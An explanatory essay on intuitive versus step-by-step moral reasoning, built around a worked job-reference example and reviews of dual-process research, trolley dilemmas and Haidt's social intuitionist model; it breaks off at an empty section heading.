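# Serial and parallel processing in moral reasoning: step-by-step argument and intuitive judgement

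## What serial and parallel mean for a moral judgement

Moral judgement is deciding whether something is right or wrong, and moral psychology is the study of how people do it. Much of the field rests on a contrast between two ways of reaching a judgement. In serial reasoning, a person takes explicit steps, each based on the result of the one before. In parallel processing, the mind weighs many features of a situation at once, and the person is aware only of the result. Psychologists usually call serial reasoning deliberation. An intuition is a judgement that a person reaches without being aware of the steps behind it. The contrast also interests philosophers, because intuition and deliberation can lead to different judgements of the same act, and someone then has to decide which to believe.

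### A job reference, judged two ways

Suppose Tom asks Ruth, an old friend who supervised him at his last firm, to write him a reference for a warehouse job. The firm dismissed him for stealing stock, and he wants her to leave that out.

Ruth has an answer before she finishes reading the message. Years of friendship incline her to agree. The new employer's trust in her word, the slightly too breezy tone of the request, and an unease she could not name incline her to refuse. She registers all of this together but notices only the resulting reluctance. In everyday English, she has a bad vibe about the request, meaning an unfavourable overall impression that she cannot fully put into words.

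A weighted sum is a crude model of this judgement. If loyalty has a weight of +4, the employer's trust −3, the tone −1 and the unease −1, the total is −1, a mild no. Adding the weights in a different order gives the same total. Without the breezy tone the total would be zero, and a slightly fonder memory of Tom would make it a yes.

Ruth can also work the matter out:

1. An employer who asks for a reference relies on it to learn what matters about the applicant.
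2. A dismissal for theft matters to an employer who will put the applicant in charge of stock.
3. So a reference that omits the dismissal would mislead the employer about something that matters (from 1 and 2).
4. It is wrong to mislead people who rely on you about something that matters to them, unless a stronger reason favours it.
5. Friendship is not a stronger reason here, since Ruth can help Tom in other ways.
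6. So Ruth ought not to write the reference as Tom wants it (from 3, 4 and 5).

Order now matters, because line 3 has no support until lines 1 and 2 are in place. Tom can also dispute a particular line. If the job would keep him well away from the stock, he can challenge line 2, and if line 2 is rejected, lines 3 and 6 lose their support, however strong the other lines are. A reluctance has no separate lines to dispute, so he could only offer considerations that might outweigh it.

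Here Ruth's intuition and her six-line argument give the same answer, but they could differ. If the theft had been smaller or the friendship closer, she might have felt like saying yes even though her argument still ended in no.

### Where the words come from

"Serial" and "parallel" are computing terms. A serial machine carries out one operation at a time and passes each result to the next operation, while a parallel machine carries out many at once. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser observed that these designs matched a distinction many writers had already drawn between types of mental process, and he thought this could not be a coincidence. Psych Web's *Two Modes of Thought* pairs his remark with an earlier description by the psychologist Jerome Bruner. Bruner wrote that analytic thinkers go one step at a time and can usually report the steps accurately, while intuitive thinkers reach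 an answer, right or wrong, with little awareness of how they got there.

Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, contrasted networks of associations that pass activation around in parallel, as brains probably do, with systems that handle symbols in sequence, as computers do. His everyday example is working out change at a cash register, where the answer sometimes comes to mind and sometimes has to be calculated.

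Experimenters need stricter definitions, which *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) provides. Processing is serial when work on each item begins only after work on the previous one has ended. It is parallel when work on several items goes on at the same time, even if some finish sooner than others. Neither definition involves effort, consciousness or speed.

The omission of speed matters because a judgement that takes longer with each added consideration is not necessarily serial. Townsend explains that parallel processing can produce the same pattern. Suppose a mind divides a fixed capacity equally among all the considerations. With four considerations, each gets a quarter of the capacity and takes four times as long as it would alone, so all four finish together, when a serial process would have finished the last one. A graph of time against the number of considerations would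 show the same straight line in both cases. If the time stays the same as considerations are added, however, the processing is probably parallel. A slow moral verdict is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that someone went through an argument.

### Automatic and controlled processing

The experiments that did most to link "serial" and "parallel" to effort and habit tested visual search, not moral judgement. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) describes how people memorised up to four characters, then looked for any of them in a rapid sequence of 20 displays, each holding up to four characters. In one condition, targets and distractors never swapped roles. For example, targets might always be digits and distractors always consonants. In the other condition, a letter that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next.

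When the characters kept consistent roles, the number people had to remember and scan made almost no difference to their performance. When the roles shifted, the number mattered a great deal, and the task was hard throughout. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that there were two kinds of processing. An automatic process is a learned sequence that nearly always runs when its trigger appears and needs no attention. A controlled process is a temporary sequence that a person sets up and keeps going by paying attention, which limits how much of it can happen at once and usually makes it serial. But controlled processes are flexible, because people can adopt or alter them quickly and apply them to situations they have never met.

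Shiffrin and Schneider also observed controlled processing become automatic with practice. Four beginners searched for letters from one set of nine consonants among letters from another set of nine. Over 1,500 trials their detection rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%. At first they rehearsed the memorised letters laboriously, but after about 600 trials they reported that they no longer did. After 2,100 trials Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the sets, so that the old targets became distractors. Detection fell below the level of beginners, and the four needed about 2,100 more trials to regain a level they had first reached in about 900.

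The experiment, in which four people searched for letters, shows that an immediate response can result from laborious practice and can persist after the circumstances that trained it have changed. It does not settle how people acquire a conscience, but if some moral intuitions form in a similar way, both findings bear on how far to trust them.

### A bundle of features that can come apart

Psychologists went on to attach many more features to each side. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, reviewed more than a dozen dual-process theories, that is, theories that explain judgement by two kinds of processing, one automatic and one controlled. The features that matter most for moral judgement are these:

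| Feature | Parallel, intuitive | Serial, deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Effort | Little | Much |
| Awareness | Of the result only | Of the steps as well |
| Ability to be stated | Poor | Good: a person can usually list the steps |

Evans argues that the properties in the right-hand column occur together because conscious thinking depends on working memory, the small store in which a person keeps information active while using it. Since the store holds little, this thinking has to go in sequence, which makes it slow. It also tires people and is easily interrupted, for reasons that need a fuller explanation.

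But the columns only describe tendencies. Shiffrin and Schneider described "veiled" controlled processes, such as comparing items in short-term memory, that run serially but too quickly for people to notice. Being able to state one's steps is also an unreliable sign of serial processing, since Evans notes that people often use conscious reasoning to make up explanations for behaviour that had unconscious causes. Ruth may have reached her verdict by working through her six lines. She may equally have composed them after her reluctance had settled the matter, which would make them a rationalisation. The lines would read the same either way, and the argument would be just as good or bad.

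Critics such as Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul have argued that the features do not occur together reliably enough to support a two-system theory. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, accept this observation but deny that it refutes their own theory. They define the distinction by only a few features. Intuitive processing runs by itself without needing working memory; reflective processing needs working memory and lets a person think about possibilities while keeping them separate from what they believe is real. They treat speed, consciousness and whether processing is serial or parallel as only typical correlates. They also reject the assumption that errors always come from intuition and correct answers always come from reflection.

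This is a reasonable defence, but it makes serial reasoning harder to study. Many experiments on moral judgement impose cognitive load by giving people a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots, to use up working memory while they decide. If Evans and Stanovich are right, an effect of load is direct evidence about working memory but only indirect evidence about step-by-step argument.

### Inside one process, or between two

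So far, "serial" and "parallel" have described how a single process works inside. Psychologists also use them for the order in which intuition and deliberation run, which causes a good deal of confusion. In a serial account, Ruth feels reluctant first and may or may not go on to construct an argument, while in a parallel account she starts on the argument as soon as she starts to feel reluctant.

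Evans named two rival accounts of how intuition and deliberation are ordered. In a default-interventionist model, intuition produces an answer first and deliberation may intervene later. In a parallel-competitive model, both start together and any conflict between their answers has to be resolved. Evans and Stanovich favour the first model and Sloman the second. Confusion arises because "serial" and "parallel" can describe either the order of the two processes or how each one works internally. Evans and Stanovich place the processes one after the other, though intuition in their theory typically works in parallel internally, while one of the processes that Sloman runs at the same time works through its steps in sequence. The simplest remedy is to use "serial" and "parallel" only for the inner workings of a process, and to describe the order as "one after the other" or "at the same time".

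Experimenters can test whether deliberation follows intuition or starts alongside it by looking for signs of conflict. If deliberation comes later and only sometimes, a person who stops at the intuitive answer has never considered the alternative and should feel no conflict. If both start together, that person should feel some. Conflict would not prove that they start together, however, because it might come from a second intuition, as the hybrid model proposes.

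### Switch and Footbridge

Experiments on moral judgement usually use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several, rather than cases like Ruth's. Two versions are very common. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Both actions would kill one person to save five, yet people accept diverting the trolley much more readily than pushing the man.

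These cases began in philosophy. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of teaching notes, quotes a version that Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1976, in which the trolley's driver must decide whether to turn it. Thomson asked why the driver may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five patients. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* reports how 70,000 people judged Switch, Footbridge and a third variant. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries, but the order of acceptability was the same in every one.

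Psychologists call a verdict utilitarian if it accepts the harm in order to save more people, and deontological if it refuses the harm regardless of the benefit. They borrowed the labels from two families of moral theory, one judging acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, the other holding that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. But a person can give a utilitarian verdict without being a utilitarian. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* that someone may endorse the push after careful thought about costs and benefits, or simply because harming a person bothers them less. Utilitarianism also asks people to help strangers as much as their own families, which a trolley case does not test. A single answer also doesn't show whether the verdict depends on the consequences. To find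 out, an experimenter has to change the consequences and see whether the verdict changes.

Researchers disagree about how much utilitarian thinking lies behind utilitarian verdicts. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* (2014) that even the deliberation leading to these verdicts is best understood as non-utilitarian. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues take the opposite side in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018).

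The timing of the answers can also be interpreted in more than one way. People who favour the push usually take longer to answer than people who oppose it. One explanation is override, in which one process's answer replaces the other's: people who favour the push had to overcome an intuition against it. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012) considers an alternative, in which two tendencies conflict symmetrically and there is no special reason to treat either answer as the reflective one.

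Such findings have four competing explanations, which differ on how intuition and argument are related. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, holds that people reach most moral verdicts by intuition and reason afterwards, mainly to justify themselves to others. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, thinks that reasoning can correct intuition and that in some kinds of case it should. A third view, with a long history in philosophy, is that good moral judgement is a trained form of perception, so an experienced person can see what to do without working it out step by step. Others reject the division between intuition and reasoning, some because they think one kind of process produces all moral judgements and some because they find that intuition itself can give competing answers.

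## Why step-by-step reasoning is slow, effortful and easily cut short

Whichever of these views is right, people have to work through a moral argument consciously, one step at a time, and they do not much enjoy the effort. Psychologists found most of these limits using tasks far simpler than moral judgement, such as pressing buttons in response to tones, so we need to ask how far each finding applies to an argument like Ruth's.

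### Two decisions, one queue

An experimenter plays a tone, and the participant presses one of two buttons depending on its pitch. A moment later some digits appear, and the participant names the highest. Either task alone usually takes less than a second. But when the digits closely follow the tone, the participant takes longer to name the highest, and the delay grows as the gap between tone and digits shrinks. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that choosing a response requires a mechanism that handles one task at a time.

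He compares it to a bank with a single teller. A customer who arrives while the teller is busy has to wait, but can fill in a deposit slip in the meantime. Suppose that in each of two tasks a person takes 150 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 150 to choose a response and 100 to make it. Choosing is the only step that needs the teller, so the person can choose only one response at a time. If the second signal comes 150 milliseconds after the first, the first choice is finished just as the second can begin, and there is no delay. If it comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the second choice is delayed by 100 milliseconds. If both signals come together, it is delayed by 150.

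If the comparison holds, a first customer who dawdles after leaving the window should not hold up the second. In one experiment, people answered the first signal with either one keypress or three. Three keypresses took about 489 milliseconds longer than one but delayed the second response by only 64 milliseconds, so making the movement is not the main cause of the queue. Perceiving is not the cause either, since people searched a briefly shown display for a green T almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone as when the two tasks were well separated in time. But retrieving something from memory does have to wait, as an experiment with memorised word pairs showed.

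Perhaps people divide a fixed capacity between the tasks instead, as in Townsend's example of four considerations that all finish together. Pashler thinks the evidence for this is weak but does not rule it out. Tasks may also interfere with each other because they are similar, but people are slowed by hundreds of milliseconds even on tasks as different as responding to a tone with a foot and to a letter with a hand.

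The queue matters because an argument consists largely of retrieving things from memory and choosing between them, and each step may have to wait for the same mechanism, though a single delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters to someone deciding about a job reference. Pashler's closest evidence comes from informal studies in which people silently subtracted seven over and over from a starting number. The subtraction interfered dramatically with tasks that required choosing a response. As in Ruth's argument, each result was the starting point for the next step.

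Pashler also suggests that the mechanism can drop what it is doing at short notice. He proposes that people can think about other things while driving because they can still watch the road and abandon the thought as soon as a pedestrian steps out. The same ability leaves any long train of thought open to interruption.

### What fits in working memory

Reasoning step by step also requires remembering earlier results. Textbook estimates of working memory capacity range from about four items to about seven, where an item can be a single digit or a familiar group such as a well-known date. Once Ruth has line 3, she can forget lines 1 and 2, and she then needs only lines 3, 4 and 5 to reach line 6. But she must also remember what Tom asked for and what she is trying to decide, which makes five items, one more than the lower estimate. If she forgets line 3, she has to derive it again, and if Tom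 objects to line 2, she has to recall it and work out what depended on it. Writing the lines down removes most of the difficulty.

Someone reasoning step by step has to hold the relevant features of a case in working memory, but someone who feels an intuitive reluctance doesn't have to hold the features that produced it. Experimenters rely on this difference when they give people a second task that occupies working memory during a moral judgement.

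### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty such answers can single out one thing from about a million (2^20). The player who chooses the thing takes a few seconds to think of it, a rate of 10 bits per second or less. An advanced typist also produces about 10 bits per second, because 120 words a minute is ten characters a second and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

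*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate is how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. It counts only what makes a difference to the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it.

The senses take in far more information. A single light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, which is about 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

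The figure of ten bits per second is rough. The activities they list include memorising binary digits at about 5 bits per second, speech at 39 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He was convinced by the low figure for conscious tasks, which are the ones relevant to explicit argument.

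Ruth's six lines come to about 100 words, or 500 characters. At one bit per character and 10 bits per second, they would take 50 seconds. Reading them aloud at 160 words a minute, a comfortable speed for a presentation, would take a little under 40. She can no doubt think them faster by leaving out most of the words. Her reluctance draws on everything she noticed in the message, but it amounts to a yes or a no, which is a single bit. So a slow channel need not make an intuition slow, because only the final answer has to pass through it, whereas an argument's intermediate results have to pass through it too.

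### Why a parallel brain thinks of one thing at a time

It is odd that a brain with so much parallel machinery has such a narrow channel for thought. Zheng and Meister describe a model circuit of only 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple perceptual decisions in monkeys, and hundreds of these circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Yet even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, though examining them all at once would give a player a powerful advantage. One evolutionary explanation Zheng and Meister discuss is that the earliest nervous systems steered animals towards food, and abstract thinking later took over the same machinery. An animal can only go one way at a time, so it would have had no use for several plans at once. But they know of no convincing proposal for which part of the brain creates the limit, and in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable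 Slowness of Thinking* Meister calls the restriction "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about."

Musslick and Cohen make a more specific proposal in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021). They argue that the limit is the downside of learning quickly. Their example is a small artificial neural network that has learned to name the colour of a printed word and to read the word aloud. Some of its units represent colours, some words, and some spoken answers. The network now has to learn a third task, indicating the word by hand. The quick way is to reuse the units that already represent words and connect them to units that represent hand responses.

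When the network has to name the colour and indicate the word at the same time, the written word interferes with naming the colour. Indicating the word activates the word units, which also lead to the spoken answers because reading aloud uses them. Separate word units for the new task would prevent this interference, but the network would take longer to learn them. Musslick and Cohen report that people, too, seem to use shared representations early in training.

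Cognitive control, the ability to direct one's thinking towards a goal, must then admit one task at a time. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) states that limiting processing is the purpose of control, not a defect in it. Musslick and Cohen add that even modest sharing between tasks can drastically reduce how many a network can run at once. The result looks like a single central bottleneck even if no single central mechanism produces it.

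They extend the idea to working memory. In one network model they describe, every stored item activates the same pool of randomly connected units. The items overlap and interfere with one another as more are added, even though the pool has no fixed number of slots.

This account also explains why Ruth can weigh several features of Tom's request at once but cannot follow two arguments at once. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) uses the term "interactive parallelism" for many units working on the same input and settling a large number of constraints together. Ruth's reluctance looks like a case of this. Two arguments, however, would be two tasks that need the same concepts for different purposes. If she tried to think through how she would mislead the employer while also thinking through how Tom might be misleading her, both thoughts would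 use the concept of misleading, and she could easily lose track of who was misleading whom. Musslick and Cohen describe the same problem in vision, where someone who sees a red car and a grey house must somehow keep the red with the car.

They do not address problem solving or planning specifically, so applying their account to moral argument is an inference. It is a fairly natural one, since they give language as an example of a general-purpose resource that many tasks share and that therefore needs control.

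Experiments on practice support them. In 1994 Pashler knew of no evidence that practice removes the refractory delay, but Musslick and Cohen cite later experiments in which people who practised two tasks together reduced or eliminated it. We would expect this if practice gradually gives each task its own representations. Ruth has never practised an argument about references for dismissed warehouse workers, so her reasoning is likely to stay slow.

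### Thinking feels bad, and people pay to avoid it

People tend to find mental effort unpleasant, which adds to the handicap of slow reasoning. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries. The participants included students, health care workers and military personnel, who all rated their effort and negative feelings on the same questionnaire. For each extra point of effort, negative feeling rose by 0.85 of a point. The link held for people with and without a university education, for short and long tasks, and for tasks with and without feedback. It was weaker in Asia than in Europe and North America, but still clear.

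Most of the tasks were only mildly unpleasant, with an average rating for negative feeling of about 35 out of 100. Because the analysis compares tasks without manipulating effort, something else about the harder tasks might have made them both effortful and unpleasant. David and colleagues tested ten such factors, including how well the task suited people's skills, and the link between effort and unpleasantness stayed about as strong. They also considered whether people on fixed payments might have felt underpaid for the harder work.

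The obvious objection is that millions of people play chess for fun. David and colleagues reply that players enjoy chess despite the effort, because winning, improving and feeling competent outweigh it. This is reasonable, but it would be hard to refute even if it were wrong, since almost any enjoyable kind of thinking has some reward that could outweigh the effort.

People's choices, like their reports, suggest that they find mental effort unpleasant. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, let people choose between a harder mental task for more money and an easier one for less, and measured how much money they would give up to avoid the harder one. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, people chose between one round of a demanding working-memory task and physical pain, and sometimes chose the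 pain.

David and colleagues describe a well-supported theory that people make an effort as long as success is possible and the result is worth it, rather than always thinking as little as they can. In one experiment, people's hearts and blood vessels responded more strongly as a task went from easy to moderate to hard, but the response fell away when the task was impossible. On that theory, Ruth will work through the reference if she cares about the outcome and thinks the question has an answer. Someone who thinks that moral questions can't be answered, or that the answer to this one doesn't matter, has little reason to begin.

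### Long chains and many cues

Step-by-step reasoning may not be much more reliable than a felt impression, which weakens the case for making the effort. Each added step is another place where the argument can go wrong. If an argument has ten steps, each 95% reliable, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps it is about 36%.

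An intuition that weighs many features can be more reliable than an argument with ten very good steps, even if each feature is a mediocre guide. Suppose the intuition follows the majority of eleven cues, each of which independently points the right way 70% of the time. The majority is right about 92% of the time, and each added pair of cues makes it more reliable because the errors tend to cancel out.

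But the cues have to be independent, and cues in one person's head often aren't. If all eleven depend on a single thing, such as Ruth's fondness for Tom, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single cue. Partial dependence is more realistic. Suppose that in one case out of five her fondness makes every cue wrong, and that in the other four the cues are independent and 87.5% reliable. Each cue is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is now right in almost exactly 80% of cases, and a thousand more cues of the same kind could not raise it above 80%.

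The calculation for the argument also understates its reliability a little, because an argument with a faulty step can still have a true conclusion. If the question has only two answers and a faulty argument lands on the right one half the time, the ten-step argument gives the right verdict in about 80% of cases. All of these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the reliability of a step in a moral argument. Whatever the real figures are, errors accumulate along a chain of steps but tend to cancel in a sum, unless the items in the sum share a bias.

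### How an argument loses

In many cases, speed determines whether intuition or argument settles the answer, regardless of which is more reliable. Suppose an intuition takes 2 seconds and an argument needs six steps of 1.5 seconds each, which is fast given how long Ruth's lines take to say. The argument finishes at 9 seconds if it starts alongside the intuition, and at 11 if it starts only once the intuition has arrived. Anyone who answers before the argument finishes answers from intuition, whatever the argument would have concluded.

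An argument interrupted partway through gives no partial verdict. After 5 seconds Ruth has completed three steps and knows that the reference would mislead the employer, but she has not yet worked out whether misleading him is wrong. An interrupted weighted sum is more useful, because the features counted so far already favour one answer. A second task that took up half of her time would double the length of each step, so she would finish in 18 seconds instead of 9, while her intuition might be barely delayed.

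In many everyday cases, people never start reasoning step by step. Ruth reads the message, feels reluctant and writes back to say no. Unless she doubts the feeling or thinks the decision is important, she has no reason to spend effort on a question she has already answered. The findings on effort are most relevant to these cases. Timing matters too, because someone who has an answer after 2 seconds may consider the question closed.

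In other cases Ruth starts the argument but breaks off partway through. The phone rings, line 3 slips out of her working memory, or the next step is unpleasant to work out. She falls back on her reluctance, perhaps without noticing that she never finished. She can easily mistake this for a completed argument, because she remembers thinking about the matter and can repeat the lines she got through.

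A person can also finish an argument and not be persuaded by it. Imagine that Tom is a closer friend, and that Ruth works through all six lines, finds no mistake and still feels that turning him down would be a betrayal. She may conclude that line 5 must be wrong, though she cannot say why. The sums above show that this can be sensible. Suppose her argument is right 80% of the time and her intuition 92%, with independent errors. When the two disagree about a yes/no question, the intuition is right about three times in four. But if her cues all share one bias and her intuition is right only 70% of the time, the argument is right in about 63% of disagreements. So it is reasonable for Ruth to reject an argument that looks sound only if her feeling against it is not the product of bias, and she has no direct way to check that.

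More time and a quiet room should help people who never start an argument or who break it off, but they do nothing for people who finish an argument and don't believe it. Giving people longer to think in an experiment can therefore leave their verdicts unchanged even if everyone reasons to the end.

### What the slow process buys

An argument's separate steps make it fragile, but they also let Ruth repair it by checking her lines one by one. If checking catches half of the errors, each step goes from 95% to 97.5% reliable, and the chance that a ten-step argument is correct throughout rises from about 60% to about 78%. For twenty steps, it rises from about 36% to about 60%. A feeling of reluctance is harder to check because she cannot see which cues went into it. She can consult the feeling again, but it will probably have the same bias.

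She can also share the argument with somebody else. Zheng and Meister predict that a direct link between a brain and a computer would carry thought no faster than a telephone does, because language already matches the speed of human thinking. If so, a person can speak an argument about as fast as they can think it. Tom can hear all six lines in under a minute and challenge any he thinks are false. He doesn't share Ruth's history with him or her mood that morning, so he may catch errors that she would repeat. Tom has an interest in the outcome, but a colleague with no stake in it could check the same lines. Ruth can't share an uneasy feeling in the same way. She can say that she has one, but the listener must decide how far to trust her.

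Finally, explicit steps work in situations that nobody has trained for. Musslick and Cohen regard this as the main benefit of controlled processing, because a mind can take on a new task almost at once by recombining representations it already has. Practised habits adapt far more slowly, as Shiffrin and Schneider found when they swapped the targets in a letter-search task.

Suppose Tom now asks Ruth for a letter that only confirms the dates he worked there, a request she has never considered. She may have no feeling about this, or only the old reluctance from his first request. But she can go back to line 1 and ask whether an employer relies on a letter like that to learn what matters about an applicant. If firms routinely send such letters and employers know how little they convey, the new employer does not rely on it in that way. Then line 3 no longer follows, and the objection to writing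 the letter fails.

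## The view that intuition judges and reasoning justifies afterwards

Ruth's six lines help her with Tom's second request whether she worked through them before she felt reluctant or composed them afterwards. Haidt thinks most moral reasoning comes after the intuitive judgement, and he would guess that Ruth's did too. He was arguing against a tradition in psychology that took the reasons people give for a verdict as evidence of how they reached it.

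### Kohlberg and the stolen drug

The leading figure in that tradition was Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who built on Jean Piaget's studies of children. Kohlberg told people stories in which moral considerations conflict, then asked what the character should do and why. In the best known, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared more about people's reasons than their verdicts. If a child said that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison, and an adult said that he shouldn't because everyone depends on the law, Kohlberg would have placed the adult at a higher stage, although both reached the same verdict.

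Kohlberg described six stages of moral development. Children begin by judging acts by what happens to themselves. As they learn to see situations from other people's points of view, they start to judge by what others approve of, and some people eventually reach principles by which they can judge society's own rules. In his view, people grow morally by reasoning better, and this reasoning is conscious and takes place in ordinary moral language. He thought feelings could be an input, but held that "the moral force in personality is cognitive".

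In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) objected that a reason can accompany a verdict without having caused it. People who think that life begins at conception generally oppose abortion. The belief may lead them to oppose it, or they may feel that abortion is wrong and adopt the belief to make sense of the feeling. An interviewer who records both the verdict and the reason can't tell which came first.

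Haidt had evidence from outside morality that people wrongly explain their own behaviour. In a 1966 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took electric shocks, some after swallowing a dummy pill that they were told would produce the same symptoms as a shock. Those who had taken the pill tolerated four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Yet only a quarter of them said they had made that connection. The others offered explanations such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a boy.

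Haidt suspected that Kohlberg's youngest participants were doing something similar when they said that an act was wrong because it would be punished. When the psychologist Elliot Turiel asked young children about hitting and hair-pulling, they said these were wrong whether or not anyone was punished for them. A child who mentions punishment is therefore probably repeating what adults say rather than reporting the rule she used.

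People who score well in Kohlberg's interviews tend to behave better, which seems to support his view. Haidt replied that the scores also correlate with IQ, at 0.3 to 0.5, and that the link between moral reasoning and behaviour looks weak and inconsistent once intelligence is taken into account.

### Six links

Haidt calls his alternative the social intuitionist model. He contrasts intuition with reasoning much as earlier psychologists had, listing parallel processing as a feature of intuition and serial processing as a feature of reasoning. He then describes six links, including the four main ones, by which intuitions, judgements and reasoning affect one another, both within a person and between people.

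On this view, an intuition causes a judgement. Ruth reads Tom's message and feels reluctant, and that feeling leads her to judge that she shouldn't write the reference. To test this link, Haidt and Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people and told them they would feel a pang of disgust on seeing a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants read six mildly or moderately disgusting stories and condemned the characters more severely when a story contained their word. Because the stories were already disgusting, the experiment is better evidence about what makes a judgement harsher than about what causes it.

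The judgement then prompts reasoning, in which the person looks for arguments to support it. Haidt would place Ruth's six lines at this stage. He compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge trying to find the truth.

The next two links run between people. If Ruth sends her six lines to Tom, they may change his mind, but Haidt thinks they would do this by giving him a new intuition, perhaps by making him picture the employer discovering the truth, rather than by compelling him logically. Ruth's verdict can also influence others without any argument. A colleague who likes her may come to disapprove of Tom's request just from hearing that she does.

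The two remaining links are private, and Haidt thinks people use them less often. In one, a person reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her intuition. He expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has plenty of spare mental capacity, and suggests the ability may be common only among philosophers. Even then, she usually still has the old intuition beneath her new opinion. In the other, thinking about a case brings up a second, conflicting intuition. Ruth might imagine being the new employer and feel a flash of anger at the reference, or imagine being Tom and feel pity. She may then go with the stronger feeling or use a principle to choose between them.

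According to Haidt, people in a moral dispute believe that their own verdicts rest on their arguments, so each side expects that refuting the other's arguments will change the other's mind. When it doesn't, each concludes that the other is closed-minded or insincere. If the verdicts never rested on the arguments, both sides are wrong to conclude this.

He presented this as a proposal. Earlier research had established each of the four main links for some kind of judgement, but not always for moral judgement. He was describing how people judge, not recommending it, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions on matters such as public health can cause disasters.

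The rare links make the model difficult to refute. If someone changes her mind by reasoning alone, Haidt can count her as one of the exceptions. His disagreement with Kohlberg is therefore largely about how often this happens, which he had not measured directly. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* points out that Greene thinks such reasoning may be common in everyday morality. Haidt did make one prediction that could be proved wrong, that interfering with people's reasoning during a moral interview should make their justifications worse but not change their verdicts.

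### Julie and Mark

The most famous evidence for the model comes from interviews that Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy conducted with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. They reported the interviews in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which appeared in a series published by the psychology department at Lund University and never went through peer review.

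Each student faced five tasks. One was the story of Heinz, included for comparison. Another concerned Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France on a college vacation, who decide to have sex one night when they are alone in a cabin. Julie is already taking the pill, and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The student had to say whether what they did was OK. In a third story, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated human body. For the last two tasks, the experimenter asked the student to drink juice that had had a sterilised cockroach dipped in it, and to sign a paper selling their soul.

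The interviewer then argued against whatever reason the student gave. If a student said that Julie might have a deformed baby, the interviewer could point to the two methods of contraception. If a student said that the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewer could say that neither did in the story. He would also argue that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting.

At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. In this small sample, the interviewer had changed the minds of about four people. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Students made such bare assertions significantly more often about Julie and Mark than about Heinz, whose story drew the fewest. Haidt and his colleagues called this state moral dumbfounding, meaning that a person stubbornly keeps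 to a judgement while puzzled at having no reasons for it.

Proponents of this view treat dumbfounding as evidence that a moral verdict came from intuition. If Ruth's verdict depended on her six lines, Tom could undermine it by refuting line 2, and she would have to repair the argument or give up the conclusion. If she had to give up every line but remained just as confident, the lines could not have supported her verdict. Something else must have supported it, and since she can't say what, it was presumably not a chain of conscious steps.

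This argument works only if we can rule out three other explanations of why the person keeps her verdict. She may have a further reason that she hasn't mentioned, perhaps because the interviewer has made it awkward to mention. She may have reasoned her way to the verdict years ago and forgotten how. Or she may sensibly trust her feeling over a clever interviewer's argument. Most of the later research concerns the first explanation.

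Dumbfounding has been very influential despite the thin evidence for it. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi system moral psychology*, say that people's inability to justify their strong moral convictions was a central reason for challenging Kohlberg's tradition. Haidt himself thought the evidence favoured intuition for emotionally charged taboos such as incest, but he treated the rest of morality as an open question.

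### Did anyone believe the story?

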